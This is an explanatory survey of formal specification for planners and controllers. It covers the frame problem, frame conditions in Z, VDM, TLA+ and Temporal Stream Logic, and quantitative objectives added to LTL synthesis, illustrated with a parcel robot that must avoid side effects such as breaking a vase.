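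Their algorithm has the same asymptotic complexity as the standard one when both work on sets of states. They compared the two on mazes of different sizes, and then changed the rules so that the second robot could jump over the first and blocking was impossible. The table gives the number of states in each strategy:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm | Standard algorithm when blocking is impossible |
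|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | 35 |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | 1,401 | 1,119 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 3,926 |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | 2,144 | 744 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | 4,938 |

Under the original rules, the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for all five mazes. Blocking also made its strategies much smaller, so a tool that selects for small controllers would favour them. The non-conflicting algorithm was slower, taking 201 seconds instead of 21 for the 3 × 20 maze.

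Maoz and Ringert, in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that many allow the system to force the environment to violate its assumptions, which suggests that the opportunity is common beyond this one family of mazes. Their tools find a minimal set of assumptions responsible for the problem, which the engineer can repair. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, leave the specification unchanged and synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where they could.

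Non-conflictingness depends on how accurately the model describes the environment. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the second robot might need to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right. If the model omits this, a strategy can leave open a route that the robot cannot actually take. The requirement also protects only what the assumptions mention. The first robot could knock over the second robot's cargo each time they passed, and the strategy would still be non-conflicting as long as the second robot could reach its corners.

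## Saying that nothing else may change

A principal who wants to protect the vase, the door, the chair and everything else in the building might try adding one short condition to the delivery formula, that nothing else may change. People often say this to each other and rarely need to explain it, but it is much harder to write in a formal specification.

Two different problems go by the name "frame problem". The modeller has to state in the world model what each action leaves unchanged, and the principal has to state in the specification what the agent must leave unchanged. Either kind of statement is called a frame condition.

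### The frame problem in the world model

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, while trying to get programs to reason about actions by logical proof. Suppose a program has to prove that someone can phone a friend by looking up the number and dialling it. Under one axiom, a person who looks up a number then knows it. But the axioms don't imply that the person still has a telephone afterwards or that the friend is still at home, so the proof fails. The modeller can add both facts as frame conditions, but n actions and m propositions may require as many as m × n such conditions.

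Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, avoid this work with a convention. Their planner, designed for a robot that moves around and pushes boxes, gives each operator (its term for an action) a list of statements to add to the world model and a list to delete, and all other statements carry over. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed an explicit axiom that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and sometimes had to prove after every move that a box had not shifted. The parcel robot's world model follows the STRIPS convention.

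Calvanese, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Reasoning about Actions and Planning in LTL Action Theories*, show how to express the same information in LTL. They represent each action by a proposition that is true at the position the action leads to. One formula per variable, which they adapt from Raymond Reiter's "successor state axioms", then covers both change and persistence. For the door it is

`G (X door_open ↔ (X open_door ∨ (door_open ∧ X ¬close_door)))`

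The door is open at the next position if and only if the robot has just opened it, or it was already open and the robot has not just closed it. The formula for the vase is shorter because no action repairs it: `G (X vase_broken ↔ (X hit_vase ∨ vase_broken))`.

With either method, a planner can correctly predict that DIRECT breaks the vase and leaves the door and the chair unchanged, but DIRECT is still a satisfying plan. The frame conditions in the world model prevent the vase from breaking for no reason, but still allow the robot to choose an action that breaks it. Calvanese and colleagues keep the formula that describes the system separate from the goal, and only the goal can rule DIRECT out.

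### Enrolling a student

Software engineers encounter the frame problem when they specify what a procedure should do. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter analyse it in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (1995), a journal article that follows their 1993 conference paper. Their example is the procedure `enrolInCourse`, which enrols a student in a course.

Such specifications usually consist of a precondition, which must be true before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. Suppose the precondition of `enrolInCourse(s, c)` is that course c has a free place, and the postcondition is that student s is enrolled in c and the size of c has gone up by one.

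On the loose reading, any program that makes the postcondition true is correct, even if it also removes the student from every other course or changes last year's marks. On the tight reading, the program may change only what it must. Most people who write such a specification intend the tight reading, but logic supports only the loose one.

To get the tight reading, the author can add frame axioms to the postcondition:

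- For every other pair of a student and a course, the enrolment stays as it was.
- Every other course keeps its size.
- No student's marks, fees or address change.
- No course's teacher, room or timetable changes.

The list soon becomes longer than the description of what the procedure does. Every other procedure needs a slightly different version of it, and if the university starts recording, say, library loans, someone has to revise every list.

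*Extracting Frame Conditions from Operation Contracts*, by Niemann, Hilken and colleagues, shows how much can change under the loose reading. In its model of a smartphone, the postcondition of `playNextSong` requires the number of the current song to go up by one and the speaker to play the song with that number. The phone starts with two songs and a credit of 10. One final state that meets the postcondition has a new speaker at a different volume, a third song inserted into the list, and a credit of 7.

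### Frame clauses in Z, VDM and Larch

Specification languages have shorter ways of writing frame conditions. In Z, the symbol Ξ marks a part of the state that must stay the same. In VDM, `rd` marks the variables an operation may only read, and `wr` marks those it may also write. Larch has a `modifies` clause that lists what a procedure may change, and everything else must keep its value.

These clauses apply to whole variables. If the university stores all enrolments in one variable, `enrolInCourse` needs permission to change that variable, and this permission covers every student's enrolments. The author still has to add that the other students' enrolments stay the same.

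Conditional cases cause more trouble. If `enrolInCourse` puts the student on a waiting list when the course is full, the clause must allow changes to both the enrolments and the waiting list. When there is a free place, the waiting list should stay the same, but the clause still allows the program to change it, and the part of the postcondition for this case doesn't mention it. Niemann and colleagues summarise the objection of Borgida and colleagues in similar terms, saying that the list of what may change tends to be too long if a specification contains conditionals or disjunctions.

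Frame clauses can also make specifications contradict each other. Suppose the registrar specifies that `enrolInCourse` adds the enrolment and changes nothing else, and the bursar specifies that it increases the student's fees and changes nothing else. The university wants both effects, but no program can satisfy both specifications, because together they require the enrolment to change and to stay the same. Without the "changes nothing else" clauses, one program could satisfy both.

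### Explanation closure

Borgida and colleagues take their remedy from artificial intelligence. Instead of listing, for each procedure, everything that it leaves alone, the author lists for each variable everything that could have changed it. These statements are called explanation closure axioms. For enrolments, they might be:

- If student s was not enrolled in course c before a step and is enrolled after it, the step was `enrolInCourse(s, c)`.
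- If s was enrolled in c before a step and is not enrolled after it, the step was `dropCourse(s, c)` or `cancelCourse(c)`.

The frame conditions now follow logically. Suppose the system runs `enrolInCourse(Ann, Logic)`. Bob's enrolment in Logic could change in the same step only if that step were one of the other calls on the lists. It is not, so his enrolment stays the same.

A true-or-false variable needs at most two such axioms, one for each direction of change. A system with 60 procedures and 40 such variables could need up to 2,400 frame conditions, but it needs at most 80 explanation closure axioms. An axiom can also handle the conditional case by including a condition, for example that a student joins the waiting list only if `enrolInCourse` ran while the course was full. The registrar and the bursar no longer contradict each other either, because each specifies only an effect, and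 `enrolInCourse` is listed as a possible cause of changes to both enrolments and fees.

The axioms have to be complete. If someone adds a procedure `expelStudent`, which ends all of a student's enrolments, and forgets to put it on the list, its postcondition contradicts the axiom. But they only have to correct the list, and the other procedures don't need to change.

Explanation closure is closely related to the successor state axioms above, which combine what makes a variable change with the claim that nothing else does. For the robot's vase, the explanation closure axiom in LTL is

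`G ((¬vase_broken ∧ X vase_broken) → X hit_vase)`

In the university's system, an axiom of this kind restricts the programmers, because a program would violate it if `enrolInCourse` changed Bob's enrolment. For the robot, the formula only describes the building accurately, and DIRECT satisfies it. To turn it into a requirement, the principal has to list only the causes they accept. If the only acceptable cause is a visitor's clumsiness, the formula ends in `X visitor_hits_vase`, and DIRECT and LATE both violate it.

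### Frame conditions in TLA+

TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, describes each step of a system by a formula in which x is a variable's value before the step and x′ is its value after. The formula `x′ = x + 1` resembles the programming-language assignment `x := x + 1`, but it lets every other variable take any value after the step. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* notes that the assignment may or may not also imply that another variable y stays the same, depending on the programming language.

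*Specifying Steps in TLA+* describes an algorithm with a step that updates x and leaves a counter i alone, so the formula for the step includes `i′ = i`. Without that part, i could have any value after the step, and the model checker TLC would stop with an error because the number of possible steps would be infinite. The paper reports that almost all programmers and software engineers think deleting `i′ = i` would make no difference. Similarly, a formula that gives only the new value of x[i] leaves all the other entries of the array free, just as the postcondition of `enrolInCourse` leaves the size of every other course free.

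TLA+ therefore has an abbreviation, `UNCHANGED v`, which means `v′ = v`. For a true-or-false variable `p`, the LTL equivalent is `p ↔ X p`. *An Asynchronous Interface* uses `UNCHANGED` to specify how a sender passes data to a receiver over three lines. `val` carries the data, and `rdy` and `ack` are signals with the value 0 or 1. The sender may send when `rdy = ack`. Sending puts a new value on `val`, flips `rdy` and leaves `ack` unchanged. The receiver may then acknowledge, which flips `ack` and leaves `val` and `rdy` unchanged.

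If the formula for sending omitted `UNCHANGED ack`, `ack` could flip in the same step as `rdy`. The two would be equal again, so the sender could send the next item even though the receiver had never taken the first.

In TLA+, the keyword `EXCEPT` defines a new record as identical to the old one apart from the fields listed. One keyword is enough to specify that nothing else in the record changes, because a record's fields form a short and complete list.

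TLA+ has no way to say that nothing else in the whole world may change, and *Stuttering Steps* (Lamport, 2018) explains why it shouldn't. A state in TLA+ assigns a value to each of the infinitely many possible variables. A specification of a clock that shows hours and minutes constrains only those two displays. If it required the minute display to change at every step, the universe could contain no clock that shows seconds, which Lamport calls a weird thing to specify. A specification can therefore say that nothing else changes only about variables that someone has listed.

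### Updates in Temporal Stream Logic

*Temporal Stream Logic* (Finkbeiner, Klein and colleagues, 2017) makes changes to variables part of the specification language. Temporal Stream Logic (TSL) is a logic for reactive synthesis that separates the timing of a system's operations from the data they process. Its formulas can contain updates such as `[y ← f x]`, which means the system applies the function f to x and assigns the result to y. The variable y is either an output or a cell, which stores a value for the next step.

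To synthesise a controller, their tool translates the formula into LTL and treats each update as an atomic proposition. It then adds the condition that, at each step, every output and cell has exactly one update, taken from those in the formula. For each cell `c`, the tool also allows `[c ← c]`, which keeps the old value.

Suppose the parcel robot's door is a cell, and the formula contains the updates `[door ← open()]` and `[door ← closed()]`. At every step, the controller can only open the door, close it or leave it as it is. If the formula reads the cell but never updates it, the controller can only leave it as it is. Unlike a free output in ordinary LTL synthesis, a cell can change only in ways that the author has written down. The effect resembles that of explanation closure, but it comes from the translation. The definition of TSL allows a cell to take the value of any term.

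This restricts how a variable may change, but not when. Finkbeiner and colleagues' main example is a music player that must pause if the user leaves the app while music is playing, and play again when the user returns. These two requirements would also allow a controller that pauses at random in the middle of a song, because `pause` is one of the updates in the formula. The added condition also allows but does not require a variable to keep its old value, so a controller that opens and closes the door all day satisfies it.

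Requirements to restore something are hard to express in TSL because a controller has to work for every interpretation of the function symbols, so it can't assume that closing a door undoes opening it. *Temporal Stream Logic modulo Theories (Full Version)* (2021) extends the logic with first-order theories, such as arithmetic, in which function symbols have a fixed meaning.

### At every step or only at the end

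For the parcel robot, the unmentioned variables are `vase_broken`, `door_open` and `chair_moved`. The most literal way to keep them unchanged is to add `G (p ↔ X p)` for each variable `p`, which is equivalent to `G p ∨ G ¬p` over infinite traces.

No plan satisfies the extended formula, and a planner given it reports that the task is impossible. In DIRECT and LATE, the robot breaks the vase. In AROUND and TIDY, it opens the door and moves the chair. It restores both in TIDY, but by then each has changed twice. The planner's result is useful because the principal learns that no delivery leaves the building untouched throughout. The principal then has to give something up, perhaps by asking for as few changes as possible instead of none.

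Under LTLf, no trace satisfies `G (p ↔ X p)` if p starts out true, as `lights_on` does. At the last position `X p` is always false, so `p ↔ X p` holds there only if p is false. The robot's three variables all start out false, so the formula works for them. With weak next, it fails instead for variables that start out false. `G p ∨ G ¬p` is correct under both readings.

The principal can instead require each variable to have its original value at the end. `X true` is false only at the last position of a finite trace, so `¬X true` identifies that position, and the requirement for each variable is

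`p ↔ F (¬X true ∧ p)`

The left side is the value of p at the start, and the right side is true exactly when p holds at the end. DIRECT and LATE fail because of the vase, and AROUND fails because of the door and the chair, so only TIDY satisfies the formula. For infinite traces, which have no last position, `(p → F G p) ∧ (¬p → F G ¬p)` requires the original value to return and stay, and again only TIDY satisfies it.

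Over five positions, with all values false at the start, three variables have 2¹² = 4,096 possible histories. Only one remains if the variables may never change, but 2⁹ = 512 remain if they only have to be false again at the end. A principal would object to many of those 512, such as one in which a fire door stands open for the whole delivery and closes at the last moment. Under the infinite reading, the robot may also put off tidying up for any finite time.

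Calvanese and colleagues mention "don't-disturb" and "restore" requirements as examples of goals that LTL can express. A principal can combine both in one formula, with `G ¬vase_broken` for the vase and the end-of-trace version for the door and the chair. A deadline can also limit how long a change lasts. For example, `G (door_open → F≤5 ¬door_open)` allows the robot to open the door but not to leave it open for more than five steps. These requirements are sensible, but each depends on what the principal thinks about a particular object, and "nothing else may change" was appealing because nobody would have to consider the objects one by one.

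### Changes that come with the task

TIDY still satisfies the end-of-trace version because the small model omits a great deal. If the model also contained `battery_full`, which is true at the start, TIDY would fail as well, because every delivery uses some power. The robot could recharge before the end, but that would change the reading on the electricity meter. The robot's own position has to change too.

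The principal can exempt the battery and the position, which amounts to writing a `modifies` clause by hand. Using a coarser proposition such as `battery_low` also helps, because it usually keeps its value during a delivery, but it can hide changes that matter.

The goal itself requires other changes. If the model contains `parcel_in_hall`, this has to become false before `delivered` can become true, so requiring everything except `delivered` to keep its value would make delivery impossible. Niemann and colleagues give an example from their smartphone model, which includes an invariant (a condition that must always be true) that the microphone is on exactly when the phone is in a call. The postcondition of `placeCall` mentions the call and the credit but not the microphone. Adding "and nothing else changes" would require the microphone to stay off, while the invariant would require it to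 be on, so nobody could ever make a call.

Nilsson and Fikes faced such indirect effects in the world model. Their planner may have derived from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, which stops being true if the robot pushes one away. They therefore distinguish primitive facts, such as positions, from derived ones, and record which primitive facts each derived fact depends on. A principal can likewise apply "nothing else may change" to primitive facts only. If the parcel's location is a single primitive variable, `parcel_in_hall` and `delivered` both follow from it and the contradiction disappears.

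Tools can do part of this work. Meyer, in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, calls framing one of the most vexing open problems in program verification and wants it to be automatic. His method infers from a routine's postcondition what the routine may change, and separately computes what the code does change. Niemann and colleagues doubt that full automation gives satisfactory results, because a specification often has several plausible interpretations. Their tool makes suggestions instead:

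1. It collects the properties that occur in the postcondition.
2. It searches the invariants for further properties that depend on these, and repeats the search until it finds no more.
3. It uses the precondition to settle doubtful cases where it can.

It then classifies each property as variable, unaffected or ambiguous, and the modeller has to examine only the ambiguous ones. For `setVolume`, for instance, it infers that the song on the same speaker is unaffected.

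A similar analysis of the parcel task would show that `parcel_in_hall` depends on the delivery but the vase and the door do not. It might therefore produce suggestions to protect the vase and to keep the door unchanged throughout. If the principal accepted the suggestion about the door, TIDY would no longer be allowed.

### Changes that other people make

So far the robot has been alone in the building. If a colleague opens the door during the delivery, `G (p ↔ X p)` is false for the door, whatever the robot does. In reactive synthesis, a specification that requires this formula is unrealizable when the environment includes people who can open the door.

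The end-of-trace version can have worse results. A robot that must leave every door as it found it has a reason to close a door that a colleague has just propped open to carry boxes through. It also has a reason to lock the door early, so that nobody can interfere with the final state.

The principal might require that everything be the same at the end if nobody else changes anything. But once a visitor moves a chair, that condition is false, and the robot may break the vase without violating the requirement.

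Attaching the condition to individual changes, as in explanation closure, works better. `G ((¬door_open ∧ X door_open) → X staff_open_door)` allows the door to open only if a member of staff has just opened it. Staff can then come and go without giving the robot permission to do anything else. This requires the model to record who did what, and it still misses indirect responsibility. If the robot startles a visitor, who then knocks the vase over, the recorded cause is `visitor_hits_vase`.

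### What the model leaves out

A frame condition can only refer to variables that exist in the model, so in TIDY the robot may scratch the vase and still satisfy all the formulas above. *An Asynchronous Interface* warns that leaving any aspect of a system out of a specification allows a possible source of error. Its example is its own formula for sending, in which `val` and `rdy` change in the same step. On a real device, the voltages on the `val` lines have to settle before `rdy` changes, and an engineer who didn't know this could build a faulty device that met the specification.

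A reader makes a related objection in a comment under Meyer's post. The reader argues that the hard part of framing is the missing vocabulary for many of the things that need to stay the same, not writing that x equals its old value.

The principal can list the variables that must stay the same, or list the exceptions and protect all the rest. The choice matters when the model grows. If the modeller later adds `vase_scratched`, a list of exceptions protects it immediately, while a list of protected variables does so only after somebody adds it. But a list of exceptions can also make an achievable task impossible without any change to the formula. This happens if the modeller adds `wheels_clean` and the task cannot be done without dirtying the wheels.

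## Adding costs to a formula

If the principal forbids every change to the vase, the door and the chair, the planner reports that the delivery is impossible. The principal can instead assign a cost to each change and ask for the delivery with the lowest total cost. The planner can then return a plan whenever some plan satisfies the formula. The specification now consists of a formula that must hold and a number that ranks the behaviours that satisfy it.

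### A formula and a number

In *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) develop this idea for reactive synthesis. A function L assigns a value to every infinite trace, and higher values are better. In the combined specification, a trace that violates the formula has the value 0. A trace τ that satisfies it has the value L(τ) − v + 1, where v is the lowest value L can take. Every satisfying trace therefore has a value of at least 1, which is higher than that of any trace that violates the formula.

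Bloem and colleagues give a controller the value of its worst trace (strictly, the infimum over all its traces).

The number can measure how a system behaves, such as how long its clients wait, or the resources it uses. *From Correctness to High Quality* (Kupferman, 2020) separates behavioural quality, which logics with graded truth values can express, from the cost of resources. Some resource costs come from building the system, such as the number of sensors, and others from running it, such as how much sensing it does.

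### Three controllers for one formula

In the main example of Bloem and colleagues, an arbiter with one client must satisfy `G (r → g ∨ X g)`, so it has to grant every request at the same step or the next. They compare three controllers:

- The constant controller grants access at every step, whatever the client does.
- The prompt controller grants access exactly when the client makes a request.
- The delayed controller lets one step pass after a request and then grants access. This grant also answers any request the client makes at that step.

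All three satisfy the formula. To rank them, Bloem and colleagues use automata that read the trace and output a reward at each step. The score is the long-run average reward. A₁ gives 1 for a step without a grant and 0 for a step with one. A₂ tracks whether a request is waiting and gives 0 only when the arbiter issues an unnecessary grant.

| Controller | Score under A₁ (every grant costs) | Score under A₂ (only unnecessary grants cost) |
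|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Delayed | 1/2 | 1 |

Under A₁, the worst client makes a request at every step. The constant and prompt controllers then grant access at every step, while the delayed controller grants it at every second step. Under A₂, the worst client for the constant controller never makes a request, so every grant is unnecessary. The other two controllers never issue an unnecessary grant.

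The tie under A₁ comes partly from scoring the worst case. Bloem and colleagues mention expected value as an alternative. If the client made a request with probability 1/10 at each step, the constant, prompt and delayed controllers would average 0, 0.9 and about 0.91.

The controllers tie under A₂ for a different reason, because A₂ doesn't measure waiting. Adding the two rewards breaks this tie in favour of the delayed controller, with totals of 0, 1 and 3/2. A user who wants quick answers can instead break it with a third automaton, A₃, which gives no reward for a step that ends with a request still waiting. The prompt controller scores 1 under A₃ and the delayed controller 1/2. The choice of costs therefore determines which controller wins under the same formula.

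### Why use both clauses and costs

An engineer could rule out unnecessary grants with more clauses, such as `¬g W r` and `G (g → X (¬g W r))`. The operator W (weak until) works like U, except that its right side doesn't have to become true. The first clause forbids a grant before the first request, and the second forbids another grant until there is a new request. Together they exclude the arbiter that alternates grants regardless of requests.

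Bloem and colleagues object that engineers easily forget such clauses or get them wrong, and often end up with an unrealizable specification. The clauses also restrict the controller more than necessary and make a clean specification less abstract. The engineer wants as few unnecessary grants as possible, and a reward can express that directly. Deadlines have a similar problem, because the right number of steps depends on how long a step takes and how many clients there are. With a reward that falls as the wait grows, the engineer doesn't have to choose a cutoff.

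In *From boolean to quantitative synthesis*, Cerny and Henzinger (2011) make the same case for programs whose threads share data. A tool has to insert locks so that the program has no data races or deadlocks. One global lock for all shared data is correct but naive. They say that excluding such solutions with further constraints is error-prone and partly defeats the point of synthesis. They would rather the tool optimise a measure of performance.

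The parcel robot had no plan left once the principal added both `G ¬door_open` and `G ¬vase_broken`. Assigning costs to opening the door and breaking the vase would have kept all four plans available and changed only their ranking.

Using costs without a formula also causes problems. Voloshin, Le and colleagues give an example in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), where a packet must travel between two computers without interference. Under policy 1, a hacker always reads the packet and passes it on. Under policy 2, a hacker steals the packet with probability p, and otherwise it arrives safely. Only policy 2 has any chance of satisfying "always safe".

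Suppose a designer tries to express this with a recurring cost R once the packet has arrived and S once the hacker has stolen it. The average costs are R for policy 1 and pS + (1 − p)R for policy 2. Policy 2 has the lower average cost only if S is less than R, so the designer would have to assign a higher cost to a successful arrival than to a theft. If the formula expresses the safety requirement, the costs only have to rank the policies that best meet it.

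### Several costs in order of priority

Bloem and colleagues combine several costs lexicographically, which means comparing the most important one first and using the others only to break ties. A lexicographic mean-payoff automaton assigns to each edge e a vector r(e) of d natural numbers. If a trace takes the edges e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, its value is the limit (strictly, the limit inferior) of

(r(e₀) + r(e₁) + … + r(eₙ)) / n

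as n grows.

Suppose two clients both make requests at every second step, and the arbiter can grant only one of them access at a time. If the value has one component for each client's promptness, serving client 1 first gives ⟨1, 1/2⟩ and serving client 2 first gives ⟨1/2, 1⟩. The components add up to 3/2 in both cases, so a sum would treat the clients equally. The lexicographic order gives priority to client 1.

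To find the best controller, the tool solves a synthesis game with a reward vector in each round. Bloem and colleagues convert this into a game whose rewards are single numbers. If the vector has two components, r₁ and r₂, they replace it with m·r₁ + r₂, where m = |S|²·R + 1, S is the set of game states and R is the largest value of r₂.

This weight is large enough because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, so play ends in a cycle of at most |S| moves. Rewards are whole numbers, so two different cycle averages for r₁ differ by at least 1/|S|². Multiplied by m, this difference exceeds R, the most that r₂ could contribute. For example, with 4 states and rewards of at most 1, m is 17, so a difference of at least 1/16 in r₁ becomes at least 17/16.

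If the formula is a safety property, the tool can build it into the rewards. For `G (r → g ∨ X g)` and A₂, the combined automaton adds 1 to every reward until the arbiter violates the formula, and gives 0 from then on. The best score is 2. Bloem and colleagues show the prompt controller as the solution, but the delayed controller also scores 2, so a tie-breaking rule still determines which one the user receives.

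An optimal controller with finitely many states always exists for a safety formula. Deciding whether the best value reaches a given threshold is in NP ∩ coNP, so either answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly.

### When the best controller needs infinite memory

Liveness makes optimisation harder. Suppose the arbiter only has to satisfy `G (r → F g)`, and A₁ penalises every grant. An arbiter that issues one grant every k steps scores 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 for k = 10 and 0.99 for k = 100. Every finite controller scores below 1, so an arbiter with a large enough k beats it. An arbiter with infinite memory can reach 1 by issuing grants only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It still answers every request eventually, but the share of steps with a grant tends to 0.

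Bloem and colleagues also give a game with two states. The controller earns 10 whenever it stays in s₀ and 10 when it moves to s₁, but nothing when it returns, and it must visit s₁ infinitely often. The best strategy stays in s₀ once before the first visit to s₁, twice before the second, and so on, so it has to keep count forever. If it stays K times in every round instead, the average is

(10K + 10) / (K + 2) = 10 − 10/(K + 2)

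For K = 98, this is 9.9.

ε-optimal synthesis makes this compromise in general. For every ε > 0, the tool can construct a finite controller whose value is within ε of the best possible one. They also prove that if any finite-memory strategy is exactly optimal in such a game, then so is one that needs no memory.

In both examples, a smaller ε makes the controller postpone the required event for longer, so it is not always better for the principal. Bloem and colleagues therefore doubt that it is useful to ask for an event to be as rare as possible when a liveness formula requires it. They suggest penalizing only unnecessary grants, which gives the prompt controller the highest possible score.

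### Cheapest routes for robots

*Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Smith, Tůmová and colleagues, 2010) applies the two-part specification to robot routes. The formula has the form `φ ∧ G F π`, where φ can be any LTL formula and π marks an event that must keep recurring, such as uploading data. The cost is the longest time between successive occurrences of π in the long run.

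Their algorithm combines a map, whose edges carry travel times, with an automaton for the formula. Some optimal route consists of an initial path followed by a cycle that repeats forever, so the algorithm only has to find the best cycle that passes through an accepting state:

1. It computes the shortest paths between all states where π holds.
2. It uses these to find, for each pair of such states, the route whose longest gap between occurrences of π is as short as possible.
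3. It connects these routes to the accepting states by shortest paths and picks the cycle with the smallest longest gap.
4. It adds a shortest path from the start to the cycle.

In the worst case, the time for the cycle search grows with the cube of the number of combined states.

Smith and colleagues tested this with a miniature car on a network of roads. The car had to keep gathering data at three parking spots and upload it at one of two others after each visit. The map had 26 states and the automaton 16, which makes 416 combinations. A laptop took about 6 seconds to find a route with at most 9.13 metres, or 3.6 minutes, between uploads. They then added a clause that barred the car, after it visited a certain gathering spot, from using one upload spot until it had used the other. The longest gap grew by 37 centimetres to 9.50 metres, or 3.77 minutes, and the computation took 22 seconds.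 With a cost in the formula, the principal can thus measure how much an extra clause worsens the best route.

The cost depends only on the longest gap in the repeating part of the route, so routes that differ in their shorter gaps can have the same cost. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ulusoy, Smith and colleagues, 2011) extends the method to groups of robots with a shared mission.

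Policies that satisfy the same formula can differ widely in cost. In *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (2017), a robot must visit three bases infinitely often and avoid obstacles. Over 1,000 simulations, the total cost of the repeating part was about 50 under the optimal policy and 400 under a round-robin policy.

A formula and a cost limit together can still leave open a difference that matters. *Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives* (Huang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must gather data, upload data and recharge infinitely often, using no more than 20 units of energy per cycle. The paper compares two 11-step cycles that meet these requirements and visit every place equally often. The operator would like the robot to start gathering soon after recharging, while its battery is full.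 The sequence "recharge, transit, gather" takes up 3 of the 11 steps in one cycle and 6 in the other.

Huang and colleagues therefore let the operator specify such a sequence and a target for the share of steps it should cover. Their planner labels each combined state with the cost so far, discards those above the limit and searches the remaining cycles for the one closest to the target. The operator has to know in advance which sequence matters.

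### Learning a cheapest policy

A learner that only maximises the probability of satisfying the formula scores the parcel robot's four plans equally. Voloshin and colleagues add a cost to break such ties. They look for a policy that minimises J + λg among those with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. J is the expected total cost before the agent settles into its long-run behaviour, g is the average cost per step from then on, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. Both J and g count only runs that satisfy the formula.

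Like the standard method for known probabilities, the algorithm starts from the parts of the product where the agent can keep returning to accepting states. It removes actions that might take the agent out of these parts, computes a low-cost policy inside each one, and then finds the lowest-cost way to reach them without lowering the probability of success.

The method requires a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state, a known lower bound β on every non-zero transition probability, and strictly positive costs. Voloshin and colleagues prove how many samples suffice to come within chosen margins of the best cost and the best probability. The number grows with 1/β and with the inverse square of the cost margin.

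These bounds are conservative. In a version of Pacman where the agent must eventually collect food and always avoid a ghost, the theory required about 350 samples per state and action for the first stage alone, but 11 were enough to find a good policy. The agent collected the food quickly and then stayed close to the ghost. Voloshin and colleagues explain that all policies that avoid the ghost are equally good, since they gave the agent no incentive to keep its distance.

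Minimising cost can also lead an agent to satisfy its formula while visiting accepting states only rarely. In one example from Voloshin and colleagues, the cheapest loop costs 4 per step but never visits an accepting state. Choosing evenly among the allowed actions satisfies the formula and costs 5 per step. A policy that follows the cheap loop but has a tiny probability of leaving it at each step also satisfies the formula with probability 1, and it costs barely more than 4. Voloshin and colleagues warn that a robot that must walk between a coffee room and an office forever may take exponential time to complete a single round under their policy. They suggest adding time limits to the formula or using costs that favour frequent visits.

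In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn in a single run without resets. They look for a policy with the highest average reward among those most likely to satisfy the formula. As in the synthesis games, the optimal policy may need infinite memory. In their example, an agent earns a reward only while it is away from a place that it must visit infinitely often. If it stays away for k steps at a time, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which approaches 1 as k grows.

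Their solution lets the agent collect rewards most of the time. At each step, with a small probability β (unrelated to the bound above), the agent enters a second mode, where it collects lower rewards and normally stays until it makes progress on the formula. For any ε, a small enough β gives a finite-memory policy within ε of the optimum. Lowering β towards 0 over time gives an exactly optimal policy with infinite memory. In seven case studies, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1. Their average reward was within 0.005 of the optimum in six cases and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

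This method can't handle the parcel task, because it accepts only formulas that no finite beginning of a run can violate, which excludes `G ¬in_lab`. Its guarantees for satisfying a formula while maximising a reward also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, at least among the states to which it can keep returning. This assumption fails if a broken vase stays broken.

Putting probability strictly before cost can be too rigid. When the door had a 1% chance of jamming, the robot broke the vase every time to avoid that risk, however high the vase's cost. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) instead minimises expected cost subject to a satisfaction probability of at least λ, such as 0.9. This allows AROUND, which succeeds 99% of the time, so the vase's cost can affect the choice. But the robot may also accept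 up to a 10% risk of failure to save something trivial.

### What the vase must cost

If the principal assigns the parcel robot a cost of 1 per step and w for breaking the vase, DIRECT costs 4 + w, AROUND 6, TIDY 9 and LATE 1,004 + w. AROUND has a lower cost than DIRECT only if w exceeds 2. If the principal forgets to include the vase, w is 0 and DIRECT has the lowest cost.

The threshold of 2 is the number of extra steps in the detour and does not depend on the value of the vase. In a building where the detour takes 50 extra steps, w would have to exceed 50. The threshold also changes if the modeller splits every step into two. DIRECT then takes 8 steps and AROUND takes 12, so w would have to exceed 4, and w = 3 no longer protects the vase. Costs can therefore be as sensitive to the step size as deadlines are.

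Adding a cost for one thing can remove the protection of another. Suppose the principal charges 4 for the vase, and later adds a charge of 2 for leaving the door open and 2 for leaving the chair out of place:

| Charges besides 1 per step | DIRECT | AROUND | TIDY | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 6 | 9 | DIRECT |
| vase 4 | 8 | 6 | 9 | AROUND |
| vase 4, door 2, chair 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 | DIRECT |
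| vase 10, door 2, chair 2 | 14 | 10 | 9 | TIDY |

In the third row, the robot breaks the vase again because the principal now also cares about the furniture. A lexicographic order with the vase first and steps second would protect the vase without an exchange rate between the two. But if the principal also ranked the chair above steps, the robot would take a detour of any length to avoid moving the chair.

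The effect of a charge also depends on how the specification adds up costs. Under a mean payoff, a single charge w for the vase has no effect, because w divided by the number of steps tends to 0 as the run continues. The automaton would have to charge for every step the vase stays broken. The total cost J used by Voloshin and colleagues does count a single charge, since the robot breaks the vase before it settles into its long-run behaviour.

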